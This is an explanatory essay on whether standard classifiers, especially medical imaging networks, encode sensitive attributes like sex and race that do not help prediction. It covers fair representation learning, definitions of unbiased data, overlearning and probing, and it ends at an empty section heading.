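# Do standard classifiers encode sex, race and other sensitive attributes that do not help prediction? Underfitting, small datasets and the compactness assumption

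## The question and the background it needs

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, and most modern classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples. Suppose researchers train a neural network to detect a disease in chest X-rays. In their data, men and women have the disease equally often, it looks the same in both, and doctors label everyone's scans by the same standard. The patient's sex therefore doesn't help predict the disease, and the network isn't given it. The question is whether the network encodes sex anyway.

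Training teaches a network what helps it predict, so a classifier might not encode a patient's sex when sex doesn't help. But sex is also one of the easiest things to detect in a chest X-ray, and it isn't obvious why a network would discard something it can detect so easily. Whether classifiers encode such attributes matters because a model that picks up group membership may come to treat groups differently. Researchers have also spent more than a decade building methods to remove this information from models. If ordinary training already leaves it out, those methods have nothing to remove on data like this.

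Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, tested a similar case on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays (their sample had 127,118 scans from 42,884 patients). They trained a network to detect 14 conditions, froze it, and then trained a small new classifier to predict the patient's sex from the network's internal values. This classifier reached an AUC above 0.90. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that disease models also encode age and race, across several tasks and types of image.

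That result alone doesn't settle the question, because CheXpert is hospital data and sex may well be linked to some of the conditions in it. Two further runs by Glocker and colleagues provide stronger evidence. The AUC stayed above 0.90 when the disease network was trained only on male patients, so that sex did not vary in the training data and could not have helped prediction. It also stayed above 0.90 for a network trained to classify everyday photographs, without any X-rays. So sex can be predicted from a network's internal numbers even when training did not reward encoding it. Glocker and colleagues stress that this kind of test cannot show whether the network's disease predictions depend on sex.

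### Ordinary training and the representation

The standard way to train a classifier is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). The designer picks a loss, which is a number measuring how wrong a single prediction is. Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

minimise over θ: (1/n) · Σ loss(h_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here x_i is an input, y_i its correct label and h_θ the model. For a yes-or-no label, a common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. For a patient who has the disease, the loss is about 0.11 if the model gives the disease a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if it gives 0.1.

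Sex does not appear in this formula. ERM favors encoding sex only if doing so lowers the loss on the training examples, but the formula also contains no penalty for encoding it.

The earlier layers of a deep network transform an image into a list of numbers, the *representation* (R), and the last layer makes a prediction from that list. In the network that Glocker and colleagues used, the representation has 1,024 numbers per scan. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of disease. The weights can make some of the information in the numbers cancel out, so a representation may contain the patient's sex even though the prediction does not depend on it.

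### Why leaving the attribute out does not hide it

A *sensitive attribute* (A) is a group characteristic, such as sex, race or age, on which a model should not improperly depend. Removing it from the inputs may not prevent this dependence because many other attributes correlate with it, as Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *Learning Fair Representations*. In a table of personal data, for example, marital status or occupation can partly stand in for sex. *iFair* (2018) describes a test in which a simple classifier could still predict group membership fairly well after the sensitive attribute was masked.

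An image has no separate column for sex or race that could be deleted before training. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, trained classifiers to predict sensitive attributes directly from medical images. From chest X-rays they predicted sex with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, race (white or non-white) with 0.94 to 0.95, and age (under 60 or not) with 0.92 to 0.93. From photographs of the back of the eye, they predicted sex with an AUC of only 0.64. *Subgroup separability* is their term for how accurately one can predict an attribute from the raw input. People cannot reliably judge it by looking at the images. Radiologists are not trained to read race from a chest X-ray and apparently cannot do it, yet MIT EECS's *Artificial intelligence predicts patients’ race from their medical images* describes models that predicted race across several types of scan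 and many patient populations.

In the opening case, then, information about sex certainly enters the network, but it is unclear how much of it remains in the representation.

### Independence, conditional independence and mutual information

We need three ideas from probability to say precisely that sex "has nothing to do with" a disease. The first is *independence*, which means that learning one quantity doesn't change the probabilities of the other. If 20 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women have the disease, sex and disease are independent in that group.

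*Conditional independence* allows two quantities to be linked, as long as the link disappears once a third quantity is known. For example, in an invented group of 200 patients, some have a visible shadow on the lung.

| Patients | Number | Number ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with the shadow | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Men without it | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| Women with the shadow | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Women without it | 80 | 4 | 5% |

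Overall, 35% of the men and 20% of the women are ill, so sex and disease are not independent. A doctor who knew only a patient's sex would predict disease slightly better than one who knew nothing. But the risk is 80% with the shadow and 5% without it for both men and women, so sex and disease are independent given the shadow, and a doctor who has already looked for it gains nothing by asking about sex.

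*Mutual information*, written I(A; Y) for an attribute A and a label Y, measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, usually in bits. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. In the table, the uncertainty about whether a patient is ill is about 0.85 bits. Knowing whether the shadow is present reduces it by 0.43 bits, and knowing the patient's sex reduces it by 0.02 bits. Once we know about the shadow, knowing the patient's sex doesn't reduce it further.

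The same measure applies to a network's internal representations. A representation R *encodes* an attribute A if someone could predict A from R better than by guessing, that is, if I(A; R) is above zero. The question about the chest X-ray network is whether I(A; R) can be above zero when A adds nothing to the prediction of the disease.

### Task features and attribute features

Dividing the input into parts helps with theoretical work. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) splits an image X into *task features*, X_Z, which the underlying condition causes, and *attribute features*, X_A, which the sensitive attribute causes. In the paper's example of a skin lesion classifier, with race as the sensitive attribute, X_Z may be the pixels that show the lesion and X_A the pigmentation of the skin.

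With this split they can define when a dataset is free of bias. A distribution is *unbiased* if the attribute features add nothing to the prediction of the label once the task features are known:

P(Y | X_Z) = P(Y | X_Z, X_A)

This is another example of conditional independence, with the lesion in place of the shadow. If the lesion pixels contain everything relevant to the diagnosis, using skin tone too will not improve a model's predictions. The definition covers only prediction, not whether using the attribute would be just. Jones and colleagues note that a disease may be more common in one group for physiological reasons, and that someone who knows the field has to judge whether a model should use that difference.

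The split is an idealisation, because the same pixels often reflect both causes. The contrast between a lesion and the skin around it, for instance, depends on both. Jones and colleagues allow for this by treating X_Z and X_A as high-level features hidden in the image, and in an appendix they draw a case with a third feature that the condition and the attribute produce jointly. A model that depends on such a feature picks up a link between attribute and condition that neither of the separate parts contains. The split is still useful because it makes the question exact enough to prove things about, but a proof that relies on it applies to a real image only to the extent that the image can be separated in this way.

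### What fair representation learning is for

The question matters most for *fair representation learning* (FRL), which trains a model so that its representation contains no information about the sensitive attribute. Zemel and colleagues introduced the idea in 2013. They wanted a representation of each person that would "lose any information that can identify" whether the person belongs to the protected group, while keeping as much other information as possible.

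Their method describes each person by a set of prototypes, which are typical points in the space of the data. A person belongs to each prototype with some probability, which is higher for nearby prototypes. Training adjusts the prototypes to minimize a weighted sum of three penalties. The first grows with the difference between the protected group's average probability of belonging to each prototype and everyone else's. The second grows with the error in reconstructing people's original data from the prototypes. The third is an ordinary prediction loss of the kind ERM uses. The designer chooses the weights according to how much accuracy they will give up for concealment.

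Later methods mostly keep this combination of a classification loss and a fairness loss, but compute the fairness loss differently. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) use mutual information to describe the ideal representation, which keeps what the task needs while pushing the information about the attribute towards zero. Mutual information is hard to compute for a large network, so a common substitute is adversarial training, which Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) developed for this purpose in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*. A second network tries to predict the attribute from the representation while the main network trains, and the main network's loss increases whenever the second one succeeds. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Hoag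 and colleagues (2025) aim to keep the disparity in every later prediction below a limit the user sets.

FRL is useful only if ERM would otherwise have encoded the attribute. Jones and colleagues therefore call FRL *effective* if the ERM representation has positive mutual information with the attribute and the FRL representation has none.

The baseline in this definition is an ordinary trained classifier, but Zemel and colleagues used a somewhat different one in 2013. They imagined an impartial party who cleans the data and passes it to vendors, who then build whatever classifiers they like. The alternative in that setting is to hand over the raw data, which reveals the attribute, so cleaning is useful regardless of what a classifier trained with ERM would encode. The objection from Jones and colleagues applies when a developer trains a single classifier for a single task and adds FRL in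 the hope of a better or fairer model, as many researchers have since done.

### Where the question comes from

Jones and colleagues state the question most sharply in their paper at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations. They argue in the main text that a model properly trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM) on unbiased data will not encode the sensitive attribute. They assume that a trained model's representation depends only on the input features it needs to predict the label (the *compactness assumption*).

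In an appendix they ask what happens if that assumption fails. An ERM model may then rely on sensitive information even though its training data were unbiased and the information had no predictive power, a result they call "rather unintuitive". They say this might occur in practice if there is too little training data or if the model is underfit, meaning that training stopped too early or the model was too restricted to learn the available relation between task features and label. In either case, they add, FRL might help somewhat even on unbiased data, because ruling out solutions that involve the attribute could help a model learn more from the same number of examples. They doubt that this matters much today, when developers train high-capacity models to convergence on large datasets.

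The passage is only a few sentences long and reports no experiments on underfitting or small samples. It is also about a model that *relies on* sensitive information, whereas the result it qualifies is about what a representation *encodes*. The X-ray networks of Glocker and colleagues suggest that encoding an attribute that doesn't help prediction is unsurprising, and may even be normal. Reliance would be much more surprising, since a model whose predictions depend on a useless attribute should, on average, predict worse.

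## What it means for an attribute to carry no predictive signal

The proof that ordinary training ignores sensitive attributes covers only unbiased data, so we need to know what "unbiased" allows and what it excludes. As a reminder, Jones and colleagues define it by this equation, where X_Z stands for the task features and X_A for the attribute features:

P(Y | X_Z) = P(Y | X_Z, X_A)

Both sides of the equation condition on what appears in the image, not on the patient's true condition, which no model receives as input. The equation also describes a whole distribution, and any actual dataset is only a sample from it.

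### Three ways to fail the definition

Jones and colleagues start from a causal diagram in which the condition Z produces the task features and, perhaps with some error, the label. The attribute A produces only the attribute features. The distribution is unbiased if nothing connects these two halves of the diagram. A link from the attribute to the condition, the task features or the label can violate the equation, so there are three kinds of disparity. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) illustrates each with medical examples.

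- **Prevalence:** the condition is more common in one group, so P(Z | A) differs between groups. Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people, so signs of age in a brain scan help a model predict it.
- **Presentation:** the same condition looks different in different groups, so P(X_Z | Z, A) differs. Suppose doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound later than doctors in another. The disease then looks more advanced in the first region's scans, and traces left by that region's machines help a model interpret them.
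- **Annotation:** groups with the same condition get different labels, so P(Y | Z, A) differs. Suppose a language model extracts the labels for chest X-rays from radiologists' written reports, and it reads English better than Spanish. Hospitals that write in Spanish then get more wrong labels, and a classifier can predict the errors from scanner artefacts that reveal the hospital.

A link between a sensitive attribute and the task can make the attribute useful for prediction, but doesn't always. If the task features showed with certainty whether a patient had the disease, a model would gain nothing from knowing that the disease is more common or looks different in one group. A difference in how the groups were annotated would still matter, because the label itself would then depend on the group.

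### Independent, redundant and chance-correlated attributes

People use "no predictive signal" for at least three situations. The simplest involves an *independent attribute*, which is unrelated to both the label and the task features in the whole population. Sex is an independent attribute in the opening chest X-ray example. An independent attribute always satisfies the definition.

An attribute that is uncorrelated with the label can still carry predictive signal. Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women and enlarges the heart, but men's hearts are larger to begin with. Sex alone doesn't help predict the disease. But a heart of a given width is more likely to be diseased if the patient is a woman, so sex helps a model that already uses heart width. This is a presentation disparity, and someone who only compared disease rates between the sexes would miss it.

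A *redundant attribute*, like sex in the lung-shadow example, is correlated with the label but adds nothing once the model has the task features. The table below describes two invented skin clinics, each with 400 older and 400 younger patients. The task feature is whether a lesion has an irregular border, and the attribute is age group, which we assume is obvious from the surrounding skin.

| Patients | Malignant at clinic 1 | Malignant at clinic 2 |
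|---|---|---|
| Older, irregular border | 150 of 300 (50%) | 120 of 180 (67%) |
| Older, regular border | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 220 (18%) |
| Younger, irregular border | 50 of 100 (50%) | 60 of 140 (43%) |
| Younger, regular border | 30 of 300 (10%) | 20 of 260 (8%) |
| All older patients | 160 of 400 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| All younger patients | 80 of 400 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

Age has the same correlation with malignancy at both clinics, where older patients are twice as likely as younger ones to have a malignant lesion. At clinic 1, a lesion with an irregular border has a 50% risk of being malignant whatever the patient's age, so age is redundant and the distribution is unbiased. At clinic 2, the risk for such a lesion is 67% in an older patient and 43% in a younger one, so age is useful and the distribution is biased.

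At clinic 1, each type of border carries the same risk in both age groups, but older patients have more irregular borders. This is called covariate shift. At clinic 2, the disease looks the same in both age groups, with irregular borders on 75% of malignant lesions and 25% of benign ones. This is called label shift. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) compared several such patterns in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. Setting aside cases where the data are a skewed selection of patients, they found that the label is independent of the group, given the features, only under covariate shift. In the other cases, they expect a model that knows the group to predict better.

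In most diagnosis from images, the disease causes the visible signs, as at clinic 2. If prevalence differs between groups, the attribute then helps prediction unless the signs are nearly conclusive. Redundant attributes may therefore be less common in medical imaging than the idea suggests.

The third situation is a *chance correlation*, where the attribute carries no signal in the population but happens to correlate with the label in the sample. For example, if a disease is unrelated to sex, a sample of 10 ill and 10 healthy people might still include 7 ill men and 4 healthy men. The rule "men are ill, women are healthy" would then be right for 13 of these 20 people, although it would be no better than a coin toss for new ones. The distribution is still unbiased, because the definition concerns the population. But ERM minimizes the average loss on the sample, which a model can reduce by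 using the correlation. Such correlations tend to be larger in smaller samples.

These differences affect training. In a large enough sample, using an independent attribute lowers the training loss by almost nothing. A redundant attribute remains correlated with the label however much data there is, so a model that has not yet learned the task features well could lower its loss by using it.

### How noise in the task features creates signal

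Clinic 2 is an example of a more general result. Khani and Liang (2019) studied predictions from features measured with random error in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*. They assumed unlimited data, correct labels, the same true relation between features and outcome in both groups, and the same amount of error for everyone. Even so, the best predictor used group membership whenever the groups' averages differed.

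For example, suppose each patient has a true severity that alone determines the outcome we want to predict. Severity is normally distributed with variance 1 in both groups, but its mean is +1 in group 1 and −1 in group 2. If we could measure severity perfectly, knowing a patient's group would not improve the prediction.

Now suppose the measurement adds random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. A high reading may come from a severe case or from a lucky error, and the group's average helps decide which is more likely. Because severity within a group varies exactly as much as the noise does, the best estimate gives them equal weight:

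best estimate = (measurement + group mean) / 2

A patient with a measurement of 1 gets an estimate of 1 in group 1 and 0 in group 2. The two estimates differ by 1 at every measurement. Khani and Liang's formula also gives a weight of 1 on group membership, by multiplying the noise's share of the variance within a group (here one half) by the difference between the group means (here 2).

The gap between the two estimates grows with the noise. It equals 2s/(1 + s), where s is the noise variance, so it is 0 without noise, 0.4 when s is 0.25, 1 when s is 1 and 1.6 when s is 4. As the measurement becomes useless, the gap approaches 2 and the model predicts each group's average.

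Ignoring the group makes the estimate less accurate. If the groups are equally large, the best straight-line estimate that uses only the measurement is two thirds of the measurement. Its average squared error is about 0.67, compared with 0.50 for the estimate that also uses the group. On average, the measurement-only estimate is a third of a point too low in group 1 and a third of a point too high in group 2. ERM would therefore favor a model that detects the group, and collecting data from more patients would not change this.

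Khani and Liang also added noise to three real datasets, which covered crime rates in US communities, secondary-school students' grades and law students' grades. Where the groups had different averages, the model put more weight on group membership as the noise increased. Among law students, men and women had nearly the same average grade, and noise did not create a gap between the model's errors for the two sexes. Khani and Liang treat a missing feature as one with infinite noise, so leaving out relevant information has the same effect as measuring it badly.

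Because the definition conditions on the image and not on the disease, a redundant attribute is useless only as long as the images are good enough. Blurring every scan in a dataset could make it useful, even with the same patients and labels. An independent attribute stays useless however poor the images are. If both groups in the example had a mean severity of 0, patients with the same measurement would get the same best estimate in either group, at every level of noise.

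### Usefulness and visibility

In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) separately measure whether an attribute would help a model and whether the model can detect it in the input. An attribute's *utility* is its mutual information with the label, adjusted for chance. To measure its *detectability*, they train a model to predict the attribute from the input and calculate how much information the model's predictions carry about the true value.

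They applied this to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions that doctors have classified as malignant or benign. Skin color had a utility of 0.000 and a detectability of 0.424, so it was fairly easy to detect but did not by itself help a model predict malignancy. The year of the image had a utility of 0.052 and a detectability of 0.862. Year is probably a proxy for the camera or the clinic, and it seems a more likely source of problems in these data than skin color.

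Utility doesn't test whether a distribution is unbiased, because it ignores the task features. Sex in the heart example helps prediction despite having zero utility, while age at clinic 1 has positive utility but adds no information beyond the task features. The skin color result therefore doesn't prove that ISIC 2019 is unbiased with respect to skin color.

Drenkow and colleagues also examined medical notes that experts had labelled for stigmatizing language. In the task about patients' credibility, sex had low utility but was easier to detect than any other attribute in any of the text tasks. In earlier work on the same notes, sex in the credibility task was the only demographic attribute that researchers could recover above baseline from the trained classifiers. This is only one case, and sex had some utility, but it suggests that being easy to detect may sometimes be enough for an attribute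 to end up in a representation.

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, express the relation between usefulness and visibility in a formula. The probability of label y for an image x is a weighted average over the groups a:

p(y | x) = Σ_a p(y | x, a) · p(a | x)

The first factor is the probability of the label for that image if the patient belongs to group a. The second, called *subgroup separability*, is the probability that the patient belongs to group a, given the image. Separability affects the ideal prediction only if the same image implies different label probabilities for different groups. Suppose a scan indicates a 60% risk of disease in a man and 20% in a woman. If the scan also clearly shows that the patient is a man, the best prediction is 60%. If it shows nothing about sex and half the patients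 are men, the best prediction is 40% for everyone. But if the scan indicates a 30% risk in both sexes, the best prediction is 30% whether or not it shows the patient's sex.

Jones and colleagues measured separability by training classifiers to predict each attribute from the images in five medical datasets. PAPILA contains photographs of the back of the eye, HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k contain images of skin, and MIMIC and CheXpert contain chest X-rays. The last column gives the share of images in each group that show disease.

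| Dataset and attribute | Images | Separability (AUC) | Share with disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA, sex | 420 | 0.642 | men 24.0%, women 19.0% |
| HAM10000, sex | 9,958 | 0.723 | men 16.8%, women 11.6% |
| HAM10000, age | 9,958 | 0.803 | under 60 9.6%, others 26.9% |
| PAPILA, age | 420 | 0.812 | under 60 6.5%, others 30.4% |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 16,012 | 0.891 | lighter 14.9%, darker 10.3% |
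| CheXpert, age | 127,118 | 0.920 | under 60 87.1%, others 94.2% |
| MIMIC, age | 183,207 | 0.930 | under 60 58.1%, others 74.9% |
| CheXpert, race | 127,118 | 0.936 | white 91.7%, non-white 90.5% |
| MIMIC, race | 183,207 | 0.951 | white 70.9%, non-white 62.7% |
| CheXpert, sex | 127,118 | 0.980 | men 91.6%, women 91.2% |
| MIMIC, sex | 183,207 | 0.986 | men 70.8%, women 67.1% |

The attributes that are easiest to detect are not always the ones whose groups differ most in disease rate. In CheXpert, sex can be detected almost perfectly, yet the disease rates of men and women differ by less than half a percentage point. In HAM10000, age is much harder to detect, but older patients have nearly three times the disease rate of younger ones.

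Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) found a wider range in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*. They predicted which company's machine had taken a mammogram with an AUC of 1.00. When they assigned the images to groups at random, the AUC for predicting the group was 0.50.

The lowest value in the table needs some caution because PAPILA has only 420 images, fewer than 300 of which were available for training. Berk, Ozturan and colleagues predicted sex with an AUC of up to 0.72 using about 2,500 eye photographs (*Learning from small data*, 2023). Korot, Pontikos and colleagues reached 0.93 with 173,819 images (*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, 2021), and Poplin and colleagues reached 0.97 with data from 284,335 patients (*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*,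 2017).

These studies used different patients and networks, but much of the difference probably comes from the amount of data. A measured AUC is therefore closer to a lower bound on what can be detected from the images, since it measures what one classifier learned from a given number of examples. A disease classifier trained on the same few images would probably struggle to detect sex too.

How accurately a model can identify sex also depends on the patients. Korot and colleagues tested their model at a specialist eye hospital, where it identified sex correctly in 85.4% of eyes with a healthy fovea (the center of the retina) but only 69.4% of eyes with disease there.

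### Why it is hard to know that a dataset is unbiased

In their 2025 experiments, Jones and colleagues assume that the original versions of these five datasets are unbiased and then add bias deliberately, though they write in the same paper that real datasets usually contain some bias and that researchers rarely know all of it. The disease rates in the table give a reason to doubt this assumption, particularly for age. Different rates don't prove that the definition fails, as clinic 1 showed, but they make failure likely when the images are imperfect.

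Testing the definition directly would require separating the task features from the attribute features, but nobody can observe either on its own. If the image doesn't reveal the patient's sex, a possible substitute is to add sex as an input and check whether the model's predictions improve. A model can already detect sex almost perfectly from a chest X-ray, though, so the extra input would add very little even if sex were highly useful for the prediction.

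Label errors can also be concentrated in one group. Stanley and colleagues list several possible causes, including poor scanners at some hospitals, less experienced radiologists, and doctors who underdiagnose certain patients. A test set from the same source contains the same errors, so a model that reproduces them will look accurate. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones and colleagues suggest that the only remedy may be to relabel the data by a consistent standard.

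They also argue that the cause of a disparity can't be determined from data alone. One group might have more skin cancer in a dataset because its members get it more often, or because only its sicker members could get a clinic appointment. Both explanations can produce the same images and labels, but they lead to different expectations about the patients a model will later be used on.

Researchers can guarantee independence by assigning groups at random, as Stanley and colleagues did, but randomly assigned groups are not visible in the image. To study an attribute that is visible but certain not to help prediction, researchers have to add a visible mark to randomly chosen images or keep the attribute constant during training.

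This uncertainty affects how we should read the evidence that disease classifiers encode sex and race. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones and colleagues attribute that finding to biased data, in which sensitive information improves predictions. That explanation is hard to rule out for most hospital datasets, but it doesn't fit the network that Glocker and colleagues trained only on male patients, because sex was useless for its predictions.

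## Encoding an attribute and using it are different things

The network that Glocker and colleagues trained only on men encoded sex, but its disease predictions may not have depended on sex at all. To find out what it encoded, they trained a second classifier, which researchers call a *probe*, on its representation. A model *uses* an attribute if changing the attribute features alone changes its predictions. In symbols, a model h uses the attribute if, for some patients,

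h(x_Z, x_A) ≠ h(x_Z, x_A′)

x_Z stands for the patient's task features, x_A for the attribute features, and x_A′ for the attribute features the patient would have as a member of another group. A probe only tests whether the attribute can be recovered from the representation. To test whether the classifier uses the attribute, we have to change something, such as replacing x_A with x_A′, and see whether the predictions change.

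### A network that encodes sex perfectly and never uses it

Suppose a network's representation has only two numbers. Let t measure how strongly a scan shows signs of disease, and let a be +1 for men and −1 for women. The network computes

r₁ = t + a
r₂ = t − a

and its last layer adds them, which gives 2t. A man with t = 1.5 has the representation (2.5, 0.5), and a woman with the same signs of disease has (0.5, 2.5). Both sums are 3, so both patients get the same probability of disease. But a probe that subtracts r₂ from r₁ gets 2 for every man and −2 for every woman. The network encodes sex perfectly and never uses it, even though both of its internal numbers depend on sex.

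If we plot the representations as points in a plane, the prediction depends only on the position along one diagonal, and sex is encoded along the other. Larger networks have many more unused directions. The network in the chest X-ray study represented each X-ray with 1,024 numbers and predicted 14 conditions, so its last layer could depend on at most 14 directions. At least 1,010 others had no effect on any prediction. Information in those directions doesn't change the loss, so minimizing the loss doesn't require removing it.

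A small change to the last layer would make the classifier use the attribute it encodes. If that layer computed r₁ + 0.9r₂, the man would score 2.95 and the woman 2.75. The representation would not change, so a probe would give the same result.

In practice, a model that uses an attribute almost always encodes it too, although in theory it doesn't have to. Suppose the representation is a single number that equals 1 if a patient either is a man or has a lung shadow, but not both. If half of each sex has a shadow, the number is 1 for half the men and half the women, so it can't be used to predict sex. But changing a patient's sex without changing the shadow would always change the number. This model would be useless for detecting a disease that causes shadows in both sexes, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce it.

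### Overlearning

The best-known evidence that classifiers encode attributes they don't need comes from *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019). The paper defines *overlearning* as when a model trained for a simple task also learns to recognize sensitive attributes that are not part of that task.

Their clearest example uses UTKFace, a collection of more than 23,000 face photographs. They trained a network to classify the faces by gender, which it did correctly for 90.38% of the test images. They then trained a probe to predict race from the 64 numbers in the network's last hidden layer. The probe was right for 62.18% of the faces, compared with 42.52% for always guessing the most common race. Race and gender are almost unrelated in these data, with a Cramér's V of 0.035 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

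Song and Shmatikov ran the same test on six other datasets:

| Dataset | Network predicts | Probe predicts | Cramér's V | Guessing | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | gender | race | 0.035 | 42.52% | 62.18% |
| FaceScrub | gender | identity | 0.044 | 1.42% | 33.65% |
| Places365 | indoors or outdoors | type of scene | 0.052 | 1.37% | 31.03% |
| Health records | mortality risk | age range | 0.149 | 16.00% | 32.52% |
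| Twitter | author's age | author | 0.134 | 6.93% | 38.46% |
| Yelp | review score | author | 0.033 | 15.88% | 33.09% |
| PIPA | identity | whether two faces share a photo | not given | 68.50% | 87.95% |

Some of the Cramér's V values are hard to explain. Each person in FaceScrub has one gender label, each type of scene is either indoors or outdoors, and each Twitter author presumably has one age label. In these three datasets the attribute (identity, scene type or author) determines the label, so V should be close to 1. A network that encoded only gender would therefore make identity easier to guess, but this accounts for little of the FaceScrub result, since knowing gender could at most double the accuracy of guessing, to 2.84%.

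UTKFace is a better test of an uninformative attribute, but a low V doesn't prove that race is unhelpful there either. As with sex in the heart example, race could still help if the signs of gender differ between races. To rule this out, Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of only one race, then probed them for race using test images of White, Black, Asian and Indian people. The probe's accuracy was 61.95% for the network trained on White faces, 61.99% for Black, 60.85% for Asian and 60.81% for Indian. Race could not have helped any of these networks during training, but the probes kept at least 93% of their advantage over guessing.

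Song and Shmatikov trained one network to predict gender and another to predict the sensitive attribute, and compared the two layer by layer during training to find out where and when overlearning happens. Their measure, linear centered kernel alignment, is high when two layers treat the same inputs as similar. The lower layers of the two networks became similar very early in training, while the lower layers of one had little in common with the upper layers of the other. On FaceScrub, even the upper layers were similar. Song and Shmatikov suggest that some tasks may be impossible to learn without general low-level features that also reveal sensitive attributes.

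They also conjecture that complex training data lead to more general features. A gender classifier trained on photographs of 500 people moved further from its random starting point than one trained on as many photographs of only 50 people. This fits the conjecture, but a representation can move far without encoding any more information about race.

### What an untrained network already encodes

Song and Shmatikov compared their probes with guessing, which can't show that the networks *learned* to recognize race. A network with random weights also turns different images into different numbers, and a probe may recover race from those. The Places365 and PIPA networks started with convolutional layers already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, rather than with random weights.

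A better comparison is a probe on the same network before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made this comparison with artificial images whose features they could control. In one dataset, each image showed a large letter (the shape) made of small copies of another letter (the texture). Another dataset varied shape, texture and color independently. They applied a linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of a network's internal numbers, to two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50.

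The untrained networks already encoded a great deal. From the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, the probe identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance, and identified color perfectly. In an untrained ResNet-50, its accuracy for the letters was about 25%. Accuracy fell in AlexNet's later layers but stayed above chance.

Hermann and Lampinen then trained the networks to classify one feature while the others were unrelated to the label. After training, probes were better at predicting the feature that the task required, unless they had already been perfect. They were worse at predicting the irrelevant features, but still above chance. So in these experiments, training removed some of the irrelevant information that the random weights had preserved, rather than adding to it.

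In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen measured both encoding and use in the same networks. Each input was a string of 32 ones and zeros with two features, an easy one that a single linear layer could extract and a difficult one that required a more complicated calculation. They measured encoding with a probe, and use by testing the network on data in which only one of the features still predicted the label. The probe could recover the easy feature fairly accurately even when that feature was unrelated to the label, but it could recover the difficult feature reliably only when the network was using it.

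Sex in a chest X-ray is probably more like the easy feature, since classifiers detect it almost perfectly. Glocker and colleagues' network supports this, because it was trained on everyday photographs and encoded sex without any training on X-rays. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI*, found something similar with five pretrained networks, including one trained on everyday photographs and one trained to outline organs in medical scans. The best results for predicting recorded sex were 90.9% on one set of brain scans and 95.5% on another, where guessing would give 50%, but the two sets had only 150 and 69 people.

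These results make it hard to attribute a disease classifier's ability to encode sex to its training on disease. "Better than guessing" is also a very low standard, since many networks meet it before training begins.

### How the probe affects the answer

Whether a network appears to encode an attribute can depend on the probe. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested several probes, including a linear one and a small neural network with one hidden layer, on six models trained to match X-rays with written text. The table shows the AUCs of these two probes for three of the models.

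| Model | Sex, linear probe | Sex, neural probe | Race, linear probe | Race, neural probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| CheXzero | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

MedCLIP seems to encode sex only weakly when tested with a linear probe, but about as well as MedImageInsight when tested with the neural probe. Sourget and colleagues also plotted the representations in two dimensions and saw no clear pattern by sex, race or age. Since the neural probe could still detect sex, such a plot can't show that the information is absent.

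If encoding an attribute means containing any information about it, the more accurate probe gives the better estimate, though still only a lower bound. But a powerful probe can itself learn to recognize the attribute. A large enough network can predict sex from raw pixels, so a powerful probe's success doesn't show that the classifier has learned to recognize sex. A linear probe is a better test of what the classifier's last layer could easily use, because that layer is also linear.

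Probes can also succeed by memorizing. With 1,024 internal numbers and fewer than a thousand patients, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Researchers therefore have to test it on new patients, not just on new scans of the same patients. *A Linguistic Study on Relevance Modeling in Information Retrieval* (2021) describes work on this problem in language models. Zhang and a colleague studied how memorization and the number of training examples affect a probe's results. Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks*, in which the probe has to learn arbitrary labels. If it does nearly as well on those as on the real attribute, its accuracy is weak evidence that the representation encodes the attribute.

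Correlations in the probe's data also affect its accuracy. At the invented skin clinic where age was redundant, 300 of 400 older patients had a lesion with an irregular border, compared with 100 of 400 younger ones. A probe could therefore predict age group with 75% accuracy from a representation that recorded only the type of border. By the usual definition, this network encodes age, although it keeps only the task feature. For a redundant attribute, a probe should have to be more accurate than one given only the task features. The single-race experiments mostly avoid this problem because race and gender were nearly unrelated in the test images.

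### How researchers test for use

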